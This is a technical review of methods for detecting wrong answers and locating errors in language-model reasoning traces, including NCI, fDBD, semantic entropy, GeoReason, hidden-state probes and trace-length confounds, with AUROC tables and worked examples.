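The main tests used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CSQA, GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. An output counted as wrong if its final answer was wrong. The comparison included perplexity, Chain-of-Embedding and three methods that generate several outputs for the same question.

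SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between an output and the other samples. The version that Liu and colleagues ran uses a separate model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. Semantic entropy sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, puts two samples in one group if each implies the other, and gives the formula

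semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log p), where p is the group's share of the samples

The entropy is 0 if all three samples agree, 0.64 if only two agree, and 1.10 if all three differ. The third method, lexical similarity, measures how much the samples overlap in wording.

These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, in per cent:

| Score | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
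|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.0 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| CoE-R | 47.1 | 50.1 | 45.6 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| CoE-C | 58.8 | 60.7 | 62.6 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 72.0 |
| Lexical similarity | 62.9 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 64.2 | 74.3 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.6 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
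| NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| fDBD, all tokens | 68.2 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| fDBD, chosen k | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

With k chosen for each dataset, fDBD beat every other method in all six columns, though by only one to five percentage points over the next-best method. Choosing k requires some questions with known answers, but the choice hardly matters. On CSQA with Llama, the AUROC was 68.6% with k = 1 and peaked at 69.2% with k = 1,000.

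The comparison may understate how well some of the competing methods work. A score that assigns the same number to every answer has an AUROC of exactly 50%. On Qwen, maximum softmax probability came very close to that on all three datasets, while perplexity, which uses the same probabilities, did much better, which suggests a problem with the maximum softmax baseline. The multi-sample methods had only three samples each, so semantic entropy, at least as *HalluScan* defines it, could take just three values. Using ten samples instead of three barely changed SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on AQuA with Llama (66.5% versus 66.0%), but Liu and colleagues did not report the same check for semantic entropy.

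On the larger Qwen3-32B, NCI and fDBD were compared only with perplexity and two other probability scores. On GSM8K, NCI had an AUROC of 75.8%, below perplexity's 76.9%, while fDBD reached 80.6%. All the scores were weaker on AQuA, with perplexity at 53.9%, NCI at 60.3% and fDBD at 65.4%. On open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, NCI and fDBD both reached about 68%, compared with 64% for perplexity. Another language model judged the answers to these questions.

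Sampling temperature made little difference to the results on CSQA. Over five runs at each of four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, NCI averaged between 66% and 68% and fDBD between 68% and 69%. Temperature could have mattered more, because both scores describe the token with the highest logit even when the software samples a different one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model soon becomes uncertain after writing an unlikely token, and that the scores then reflect this uncertainty. They did not test that explanation directly, but a version of NCI that used the sampled token instead gave almost the same results.

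The scores are also cheap. Generating a token took 31.9 milliseconds without a detector, 32.5 with NCI and 32.7 with fDBD.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. But the traces in their main tests were probably not very long either, since their prompts contained brief worked examples and told the models not to start new paragraphs. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average output of about 35 tokens for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model given the same worked examples. The traces of current reasoning models can be hundreds of times longer.

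### OOD status or confidence

With the centre at the origin and no biases, the two formulas simplify:

NCI = top logit ÷ length of z

fDBD with k = 1 = (top logit − second logit) ÷ (length of z × length of (w_top − w_second))

NCI is a rescaled top logit, and fDBD with k = 1 is a rescaled margin between the top two logits. Since k = 1 did nearly as well as the best k on CSQA, that margin seems to provide most of the useful information in fDBD. Dividing by the length of z may also make little difference. Liu, Hou and colleagues note that current models typically normalise the hidden state just before the output layer, which leaves less variation in its length.

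The language-model versions measure how strongly the model favours one token, which is a form of confidence, and nothing in either formula represents sound reasoning. They use only the model's weights and its current hidden state, whereas the image detectors used the mean of real training data.

Liu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that OOD detection and hallucination detection both "boil down to measuring the model's uncertainty", so a good measure of uncertainty should work for either. That is a reasonable defence of borrowing the formulas, but it means no longer claiming that the detector has recognised unfamiliar reasoning. Li and colleagues also dispute that uncertainty shows whether an input is out of distribution. In their tests with 14 image classifiers, detectors using logit-based scores accepted an average of more than 60% of OOD images as familiar, at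 a threshold that accepted 95% of the images that were familiar.

The OOD reading still has some support, because NCI can differ from ordinary confidence. In the worked example, the state (1, −3) gives the first token a probability of 0.87, almost the same as the equally long state (3, 1) does, but its NCI is only 0.32, compared with 0.95 for (3, 1). The state (1, −3) does not point towards any of the three vectors, and the first token is the most probable only because the others fit even worse. The softmax probability does not show this. A hidden state that fits no token well might be a sign of unfamiliar text, but Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they labelled outputs only as right or wrong.

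Those are the right labels for finding errors, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises OOD research for not using them. The evidence that NCI and fDBD detect errors is therefore better than the evidence that they detect anything out of distribution. Success at one would not guarantee success at the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods tuned for OOD detection generally do less well at detecting a classifier's own errors.

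The distinction matters because confidence scores are likely to miss errors that a model makes confidently. If a model strongly favours averaging the cyclist's two speeds, it will write "30 + 20" with a large margin over the alternatives, and both scores will probably rate the trace as sound. Liu, Hou and colleagues, who include most of the original team, call the square of NCI a "confidence guidance score" and use it to push hidden states towards more confident choices during generation. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, this raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points overall and by 6.7 points on the least confident quarter of the questions. They warn that it can also reinforce confidently wrong answers.

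### Follow-up tests and newer scores

No independent team seems to have replicated the NCI and fDBD results. The follow-up by Liu, Hou and colleagues gives further AUROCs for squared NCI on three models and four datasets, ranging from 50% to 77% at the final layer. On AQuA, squared NCI was no better than guessing with the small Llama, but its AUROC reached about 76% with two Qwen models.

AQuA's test set has only 254 questions. If half of the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 76% has a margin of error of about six points. Comparisons between scores on the same answers are somewhat more precise, but a lead of two or three points on this dataset could still be due to chance.

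The final layer may not be the best place to measure. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that recent studies have found stronger signals of hallucination in the middle layers. The follow-up reports squared NCI results for only the last three layers, of which the final one was best in nine of twelve cases.

Other researchers have taken a different score from OOD detection, the energy of the logits. *D²HScore* (2025) gives a version for language models:

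energy = −T × log(sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over the vocabulary), averaged over the output's tokens

T is a temperature, and higher energy is more suspicious. Unlike softmax, energy depends on the overall size of the logits. With T = 1, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.4, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 have an energy of −12.4. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the probabilities in semantic entropy with energies and reports significantly better detection, although it still groups samples by meaning.

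*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for discrepancies between energy values as the model generates text. The paper tests this method, which needs no training, on nine benchmarks and synthetic arithmetic. The score works best as the minimum over the tokens of the exact answer. Outside the answer, it raises false alarms on punctuation and the first words of sentences, where a model may be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the facts. Averaging NCI or fDBD over a whole trace includes those tokens.

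Entropy methods can also work from a single output. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the average and highest token entropy of one output into a score, using a calibrated reference distribution. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, there was no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need several samples.

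*U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) is the best recent comparison on larger reasoning models. It tests many confidence scores, though not NCI or fDBD, on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, with questions ranging from trivia to olympiad mathematics. Mean AUROC was 66.9% for log-perplexity, 67.3% for average entropy and 67.8% for semantic entropy with ten samples. Semantic entropy's poor results in the earlier comparison may therefore partly reflect the small number of samples used there. The paper's own score, which multiplies average entropy by a measure of how closely a hidden state aligns with words expressing doubt, reached 71.1%. Simply counting the tokens in the output gave 68.6%.

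### What these AUROCs mean in practice

In the tests of NCI and fDBD on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3-32B, AUROCs ran from about 60% to 81%. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the scores of the right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread. The table shows how many right answers a detector would flag in order to catch half of the errors, and how many to catch 95% of them:

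| AUROC | Right answers flagged to catch 100 errors | Share of those flags that are errors | Right answers flagged to catch 190 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 288 | 26% | 721 |
| 76% | 127 | 44% | 593 |
| 81% | 86 | 54% | 525 |

At 60%, a flagged answer is only slightly more likely to be wrong than an answer picked at random, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. At 76%, a typical figure for the two mathematics datasets in the main tests, a flagged answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong as a random one. This could help someone decide which answers to check first, or which questions to send to a stronger model. None of these detectors could be used to certify answers as correct without also flagging many correct ones. Even at 81%, the threshold that catches 190 of the 200 errors also flags about two thirds of the right answers.

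## Finding the point where a trace goes wrong

Because averages such as perplexity and fDBD can miss a single mistake, some detectors score each step separately. Suppose a detector gives a suspicion score to each step of two ten-step traces:

| Trace | Step scores | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong step | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| No wrong steps, unusual style | 1.5 at every step | 1.5 | 1.5 |

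The average score makes the sound trace look more suspicious than the flawed one. The highest score ranks the two correctly and shows which step to check, but each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm.

### The first error and how people label it

Researchers usually look for the first error in a trace because later steps are hard to judge. In the cyclist trace with the swapped travel times, the first error is 60 ÷ 30 = 3. The third step, 3 + 2 = 5, is true, but both of its inputs are wrong.

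*ProcessBench* (2024) provides 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems for this task. A detector must identify the first wrong step in each solution or declare the whole solution correct. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, most of the problems are of competition or olympiad standard, and human annotators marked where the errors occur. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that the benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. A detector that finds the first wrong step in 60% of faulty solutions and accepts 80% of correct ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or 69%. A detector that never flags an error has an F1 of zero because its accuracy on faulty solutions is zero.

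Solutions that reach the right answer often contain a step labeled wrong. The share that did was 3.5% for GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two harder collections. Many of the errors came within the first few steps.

PRM800K is another set of mathematical solutions with a correctness label for each step. Researchers use it mainly to train process reward models, supervised networks that score individual steps. Human labels seem hard to replace for this training. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that a process reward model trained on automatically inferred labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench.

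### GeoReason

Alvarez and Baheri built their detector, GeoReason, on the idea that correct reasoning moves fairly smoothly from one step to the next, while a first error makes the hidden states jump. Their first version, the "teacher", works as follows:

1. Average the last-layer hidden states of the tokens in each step.
2. Subtract the mean of the trace's correct steps and divide by their spread. This should remove the effects of topic and writing style.
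3. Project the result onto 16 directions in which first errors stand out from correct steps.
4. Measure how the projected point moves from step to step.
5. Feed the measurements to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the step is wrong.

The third stage uses contrastive principal component analysis. The ordinary version finds the directions in which data vary most. The contrastive version looks for directions in which first errors vary a lot, or have a different mean, and correct steps vary little. With the standard setting, the value of a direction is

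(difference in means)² + variance of first errors − variance of correct steps

Suppose first errors and correct steps have the same mean along one axis, with variances of 10 and 9. Along a second axis, their means differ by 2 and their variances are 4 and 1. The values are 0 + 10 − 9 = 1 for the first axis and 2² + 4 − 1 = 7 for the second, so the method ranks the second axis higher, even though first errors vary more along the first.

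In the fourth stage, velocity is the size of the change since the previous step, and acceleration is the size of the change in that change. The other features are the point's position, its distance from the centre (both raw and rescaled), a running average of squared velocity and acceleration, and whether the latest move continues in the same direction as the one before. Here is an invented trace in one dimension, with its first error at step 4:

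| Step | Position | Velocity | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

GeoReason reports the first step to cross its threshold. With a threshold of 3 on acceleration, that is step 4. Picking the largest value would wrongly give step 5, because acceleration peaks when the trace swings back towards normal.

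The theory behind these features comes from optimal transport, which studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. A "transition" consists of a position and its first and second changes. The cost of moving an observed transition to the set of correct ones is its average squared distance from them, weighted by direction. In one dimension, with correct transitions at 0 and 2, a transition at 5 has a cost of (25 + 9) ÷ 2 = 17, which equals its squared distance from their mean (16) plus their variance (1). If the weights come from the inverse covariance matrix, the cost is the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The theory therefore applies a familiar distance to movement between steps and, like other uses of that distance, assumes that normal examples form a single cluster. The neural network calculates features related to this cost, not the cost itself.

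### A guarantee that assumes a visible error

Alvarez and Baheri prove that the first threshold crossing usually identifies the first error if three conditions hold. Correct steps must rarely cost much more than their average, the estimated costs must be accurate, and the first error must exceed the average by a clear margin. They set the threshold halfway up that margin. The chance of finding exactly the right step is then at least

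1 − (chance that the error lacks the margin) − (chance that the estimates are off) − (number of earlier steps) × (chance that a correct step strays too high)

If these chances are 5%, 2% and 0.5%, the bound is 91% for an error at step 5 and 73% for an error at step 41. The bound doesn't depend on later steps, so it holds even if the hidden states return to normal after the error.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the margin assumption. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a mistaken plan will disturb the hidden states, and Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that no detector based on geometry alone can be guaranteed to find an error that looks like correct reasoning. As evidence for a visible jump, they report that 83.9% of first errors lay more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of the steps after an error. However, they had chosen the projection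 to separate first errors from correct steps.

### GeoReason on familiar and unfamiliar data

Since the teacher cannot score an unlabelled trace, Alvarez and Baheri also trained a "student", which learns from the step labels and the teacher's probabilities but afterwards needs only hidden states. It reads the sequence in both directions, so it has to wait for the trace to end. These are the results on familiar data, in per cent:

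| Detector | ProcessBench, step AUROC | ProcessBench, first error found | PRM800K, step AUROC | PRM800K, first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.0 | 68.7 | 98.5 | 88.4 |
| Student | 75.0 | 34.4 | 99.8 | 92.9 |
| Token entropy | 57.1 | 46.3 | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Perplexity | 51.2 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 67.8 | 24.4 | 91.3 | 68.8 |
| Attention-based score | 61.9 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 49.2 |

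The student did very well on PRM800K, but on ProcessBench it found the first error less often than token entropy did. About 35% of ProcessBench solutions contain no error. If the reported accuracy counts unflagged error-free solutions as correct, which the paper doesn't make clear, a detector that never flagged anything would match the student.

The step AUROCs may also be inflated. GeoReason treats every step after the first error as wrong, so wrong steps tend to come later in a trace than correct ones, and a detector could raise its AUROC just by tracking position. There is no comparison with a rule that uses only the step number.

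The teacher has another advantage because its second stage partly reveals the labels. If only the first step of a trace is correct, the mean of the correct steps is that step and their spread is zero. The first step's rescaled vector is then zero, while dividing by a number close to zero makes every later vector enormous. The teacher could therefore identify the error without detecting anything about reasoning. The effect is weaker when more steps are correct, but calculating the mean still requires knowing which steps those are.

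When Alvarez and Baheri trained on one of three model families (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and tested on another, the teacher's AUROC stayed between 90% and 92%. The student's fell from about 94% on the same family to between 33% and 59% on the others. Some of this drop is unsurprising, since the individual numbers in a hidden state have no shared meaning across model families. The teacher, however, used the labels of each new trace to set its centre and scale, which may have helped it transfer.

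They also left out one dataset at a time during training and tested on it. The other two datasets were HaluEval, which contains generated hallucinations, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness.

| Dataset left out | Teacher, AUROC | Student, AUROC | Teacher, first error found | Student, first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 59.2 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 38.7 |
| PRM800K | 69.0 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 9.7 |
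| HaluEval | 86.7 | 58.3 | 69.5 | 59.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 91.3 | 51.4 | 89.0 | 50.4 |

The teacher's AUROC fell from 91% to 59% on ProcessBench, although Alvarez and Baheri describe its transfer as stable. The teacher's performance is best treated as an upper limit on what this approach could achieve with perfect knowledge of the correct steps, and that limit was low on unfamiliar mathematics.

They attribute the student's failures to lost margins. If the teacher scores a step at 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5, a student error of 0.06 can change the decision, even if the student's average error is small. This does not explain why the teacher failed on ProcessBench.

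Both versions of GeoReason learn from labelled mistakes, although the paper describes errors as anomalies, or departures from normal movement. Even the directions in which the teacher measures movement depend on those labelled mistakes. The collapse in performance on new data is more consistent with learning the patterns of particular errors than with learning what sound reasoning looks like in general.

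### Attention heads and computation graphs

Each attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each producing a vector. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) sampled right and wrong answers to the same problems and calculated how each head's average output differed between them. The main directions of those differences form the head's "error subspace". To score a new output, they subtract the head's mean output on correct traces, then take the squared length of the part of the result that lies in this subspace.

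If the subspace is the first of three axes and the correct mean is zero, the output (2, 5, 1) scores 4, while (0, 50, 0) scores zero even though it is much further from the mean. The method is supervised because its directions come from errors, so it detects a known kind of departure. Its thresholds come from correct traces.

On held-out mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, some heads had an AUROC above 65% for detecting wrong answers. That test used one label per trace, so it doesn't show whether the drift begins at the first error. When Li, Guruprasad and colleagues removed the error component from outputs that crossed the threshold, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 86.0% to 86.7% on GSM8K. The subspace therefore seems to contain something relevant to errors, though it may not locate them.

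In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced each feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the block using a small number of active features that are easier to interpret. For each reasoning step, they built a graph showing which features influenced one another and the output. They then trained a supervised classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features.

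The Meta researchers had to generate and label their own traces because datasets such as PRM800K contain text but not the internal state that produced it. GeoReason took its traces from such datasets, so its hidden states may come from a model reading a mistake rather than the model that made it.

The graph classifier worked well on familiar tasks but transferred poorly. These are its AUROCs for individual steps:

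| Training data | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Best training-free score | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

Catching 95% of wrong steps on GSM8K still meant flagging 80% of correct ones. The training-free scores were weaker, and they remained weak when applied to single steps instead of whole traces. On GSM8K steps, perplexity had an AUROC of 55% and CoE-C had 54%.

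In a two-dimensional plot of the graph features, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct steps, and some correct steps lay in a region that contained no wrong ones. An anomaly detector that flagged steps far from the centre of the correct ones would miss many errors and flag some correct steps. The plot leaves out most of the features' dimensions, but it suggests that the classifier succeeded by learning where errors lie among ordinary steps.

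In one example, the researchers also corrected the model's error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the researchers found a highly active feature associated with multiplication in the graph. When they set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. They consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking.

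### The last point of recovery

A model can notice a mistake and correct it, so the first error in a trace is not always the one that ruins it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the step after which recovery became very unlikely. They stopped traces at various points, had the model continue several times from each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They considered recovery lost at the first point where this rate was 10% or less and stayed that low for the rest of the trace.

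Suppose the success rates after steps 0 to 5 are 75%, 50%, 0%, 50%, 0% and 0%. The model loses recovery at step 4. Step 2 doesn't count, because the success rate rises again afterwards.

Subhnil and colleagues studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. They sorted wrong traces into those that had almost no chance of success from the start, those that became unrecoverable partway through, and those that could still have succeeded at every point tested. They trained a supervised probe, a small network that reads hidden states, to predict whether the final answer was right. With the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the traces that became unrecoverable partway through as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of those that stayed recoverable. The probe's overall AUROC was 81%, so a probe can score well across whole traces and still miss most of those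 that one step made unrecoverable.

The team compared how well its probes located that step with how well a simple rule did. The rule uses only the trace's length and always guesses the same fraction of the way through. A guess counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the actual one. The rule is a strong baseline because recovery tended to disappear late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

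A probe trained directly on the lost-recovery steps of the smaller model was right 46.3% of the time, and the length rule was right 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes led the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one training set-up and had no clear lead in the other. With the larger model, a different probe scored 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

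The team also tried a method close to pure anomaly detection, which used no training and measured the distance between each step's hidden state and the states of correct traces for the same problem. Its AUROC for finding the step where a trace went wrong was close to 50% at every layer tested. The sample had only 76 traces, but the test favoured the detector, since a real user would not have correct traces for the same problem.

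Both tests have weaknesses that could hide a real signal. The labels depend on as few as four continuations from each point, and for about half the traces, the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues think noisy labels are the bigger problem. Searching directly with continuations came within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4% of cases, but this search reused the continuations that defined the labels.

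### Order and repetition in written traces

Some errors may lie in how a trace is organised rather than in any one step. Sourav and Balwani studied this with Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula. For example, "A or B" and "(not A) or B" are both satisfied if B is true, but no choice satisfies both "A" and "not A". A program can check every answer.

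They chose difficulty levels at which each model solved between 30% and 90% of the problems. They then used text rules to label each sentence as planning, assigning values, verifying, backtracking, finishing or something else. From these labels they calculated how often the trace returned to recent patterns (its cycle rate) and how unpredictable the next label was (its transition entropy).

Their main comparison matched traces on the same formula and prompt, with one model wrong and another right. Llama3-8B's wrong traces were shorter, more repetitive and less varied than Qwen3-14B's correct ones, and they began to state an answer 77% of the way through instead of 90%. Matching the problem does not remove differences in the models' styles, however. The last two columns of the table compare right and wrong traces from Llama3-8B alone:

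| Feature | Llama wrong | Qwen right | Llama wrong | Llama right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 3,294 | 7,936 | 3,449 | 3,208 |
| Verifying sentences | 61% | 49% | 60% | 63% |
| Backtracking sentences | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Cycle rate | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Transition entropy | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Most of the pattern disappears when the right and wrong traces come from the same model. In all three models the researchers tested this way, wrong traces contained slightly less verification and cycling than right ones. Only backtracking was consistently and clearly more common in wrong traces.

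Sourav and Balwani also tested whether such features could give early warning. They set each model's threshold using its own correct traces, as a reference-based detector would, and tested it on other problems. The detector flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead. It flagged 78% of OLMo2-13B's but only 36% of Llama3-70B's, with a median warning of zero sentences. They report no false alarm rates, and the AUROC for the two smaller models rose above chance only near the end of the trace, so many of the early flags may have been uninformative.

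Failures looked different on unsatisfiable formulas, where the models had to prove that no solution exists. Llama3-70B's accuracy fell from 53% on satisfiable formulas to 16% on unsatisfiable ones, mostly because it claimed to have found a solution. These wrong traces contained more verification and cycling than correct ones, and less searching for contradictions. For a given model, extra checking was therefore a weak sign of success on satisfiable formulas but a sign of failure on unsatisfiable ones. To interpret this pattern, a detector would need to know whether the formula is satisfiable, which is what the model is trying to determine.

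Even after the researchers removed features related to the stated answer, the patterns separated right from wrong traces on unsatisfiable problems with AUROCs of 80% to 91%. When the researchers used only the sentences before the answer, the AUROCs fell to between 51% and 57%.

They then reran 52 cases in which Llama3-70B had made a false claim. The model answered 44 correctly when the prompt suggested looking for contradictions, compared with six after a general request to try again. The more successful prompt also mentioned that the formula might be unsatisfiable, which was true of every formula in the test. The model could therefore produce the right answer with guidance, but the test doesn't show that a detector could safely decide when to give that guidance.

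Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, classified steps in order to stop models from reasoning for longer than they needed to. A further analysis compared right and wrong traces on 1,000 competition problems, using 13 step types such as recalling a definition or verifying a result. They counted a loop whenever a model went from evaluating its answer to building it and back again:

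| Model | Step-type entropy, right | Step-type entropy, wrong | Loops, right | Loops, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.61 | 1.82 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.59 | 1.86 | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.77 | 1.99 | 6.4 | 15.9 |

The entropies are for the first half of each trace. An entropy of 1.61 corresponds to five equally common types of step, and 1.82 to about six. If the values follow bell curves, the reported averages and spreads imply an AUROC of roughly 67% to 69%. Belkhiter and colleagues did not build or test an error detector based on these measures.

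The loop counts are not adjusted for trace length, and longer traces have more opportunities to loop. Difficulty may also account for part of the difference. For the smallest model, 59% of the wrong traces came from the hardest of the five difficulty levels, compared with 26% of the right ones. The direction of the entropy difference may not generalise. The wrong traces in Sourav and Balwani's main comparison were less varied, although the two papers measure variety differently.

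## Length, difficulty and format as rival explanations

Models usually write longer traces for harder questions, which they also get wrong more often. Longer traces contain more loops, steps and hedging words, so a count of any of these can predict errors even if it doesn't measure anything about the reasoning. A measure can also predict errors only because it varies with the question's topic or the answer's format.

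Suppose a model attempts 20 questions ten times each. It always writes 500 tokens on the ten easy questions and 5,000 on the ten hard ones:

| Questions | Trace length | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 20 | 80 |

The 90 wrong answers and 110 right ones make 9,900 pairs. The wrong answer has the longer trace in 7,200 of them and the shorter one in 200. The other 2,500 are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC of length is therefore (7,200 + 1,250) ÷ 9,900, or 85%. But all ten traces for any one question have the same length, so the AUROC within a question is only 50%.

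Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of comparison:

overall AUROC = λ × same-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × different-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example it is 250 ÷ 9,900, or 2.5%. Ranking all 250 of those pairs correctly, with the others unchanged, would raise the overall AUROC only from 85.4% to 86.6%. Many studies collect one answer per question, which makes λ zero. A high AUROC in such a study does not by itself show that the detector learned anything about the attempt beyond which question was being answered.

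### How well length predicts errors

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested trace length as a measure of confidence. With one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the AUROC for length ranged from 62% to 81% on ten datasets and averaged 73%. Across the models they tested, length did about as well as asking the model how confident it was, and adding the two scores usually worked better than using either alone.

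They then sorted 10,000 mathematics questions by difficulty, using ratings from GPT-4o. Length still predicted better than chance within each level, so it carried some information beyond those ratings. But questions within a level can still differ in difficulty, and the questions GPT-4o rated as hard may not be the ones that are hard for the model under test.

Comparing attempts at the same problem is a stricter test. *ShorterBetter* (2025) did this with two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and their wrong answers were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than their right ones. According to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), most of the extra text comes after the reasoning has gone wrong. Length can therefore result from an error as well as indicate a hard question.

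Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes response length informative. Althoubi (2026) disagrees in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. On MATH-500, Althoubi found that length had almost the same average AUROC for models in reasoning mode (87.2%) as for models without it (87.8%). Althoubi attributes the earlier result to question format. Length had AUROCs of 76% to 97% on open-ended mathematics but only 52% to 80% on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length.

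Other measures can be proxies for length. In Althoubi's tests, a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 80.7% with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that could be predicted from length, the AUROC fell to 47.4%. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) identifies length as a confound in measurements of how hidden states move during generation, which is a concern for any detector that relies on such movement.

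*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often detect hallucinations as well as or better than more sophisticated methods.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

Some predictors don't use a reasoning trace. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states taken after a model had read a question but before it had written anything. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right, including on knowledge datasets they were not trained on, but generalised poorly to mathematics.

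Knowing which dataset a question comes from may be enough to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark and predicted models' successes with an AUROC of 80.6%, although this method cannot distinguish two tasks in the same benchmark. The TV Score could benefit from the same shortcut in any test that mixed MultiArith with another dataset.

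Bulut built a question-only baseline from each problem's official difficulty, its topic, simple statistics of its text and the identity of the model. The baseline predicted success with an AUROC of 83%. This rose to 85% when Bulut added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the trace, including entropy and the movement of hidden states, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The test set had only 17 problems, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

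Bulut provides clearer evidence by reconstructing a published type of probe that predicts the outcome from the start of a trace. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 84.9% across problems but 49.6% within them, so it was detecting which problems were hard. This result covers only the start of the trace, and later tokens may be more informative. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that information about difficulty appears early, while the weaker information about whether a particular answer is right is concentrated near the end.

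### Clues in the candidate answers

In some benchmarks, a detector must choose between a right and a wrong answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) tested a rule that always picks the shorter answer, without using a model. The rule was right 88.8% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, where guessing would score 50%. The right answers were shorter by an average of 3.3 tokens on TriviaQA and 11.6 on HaluEval.

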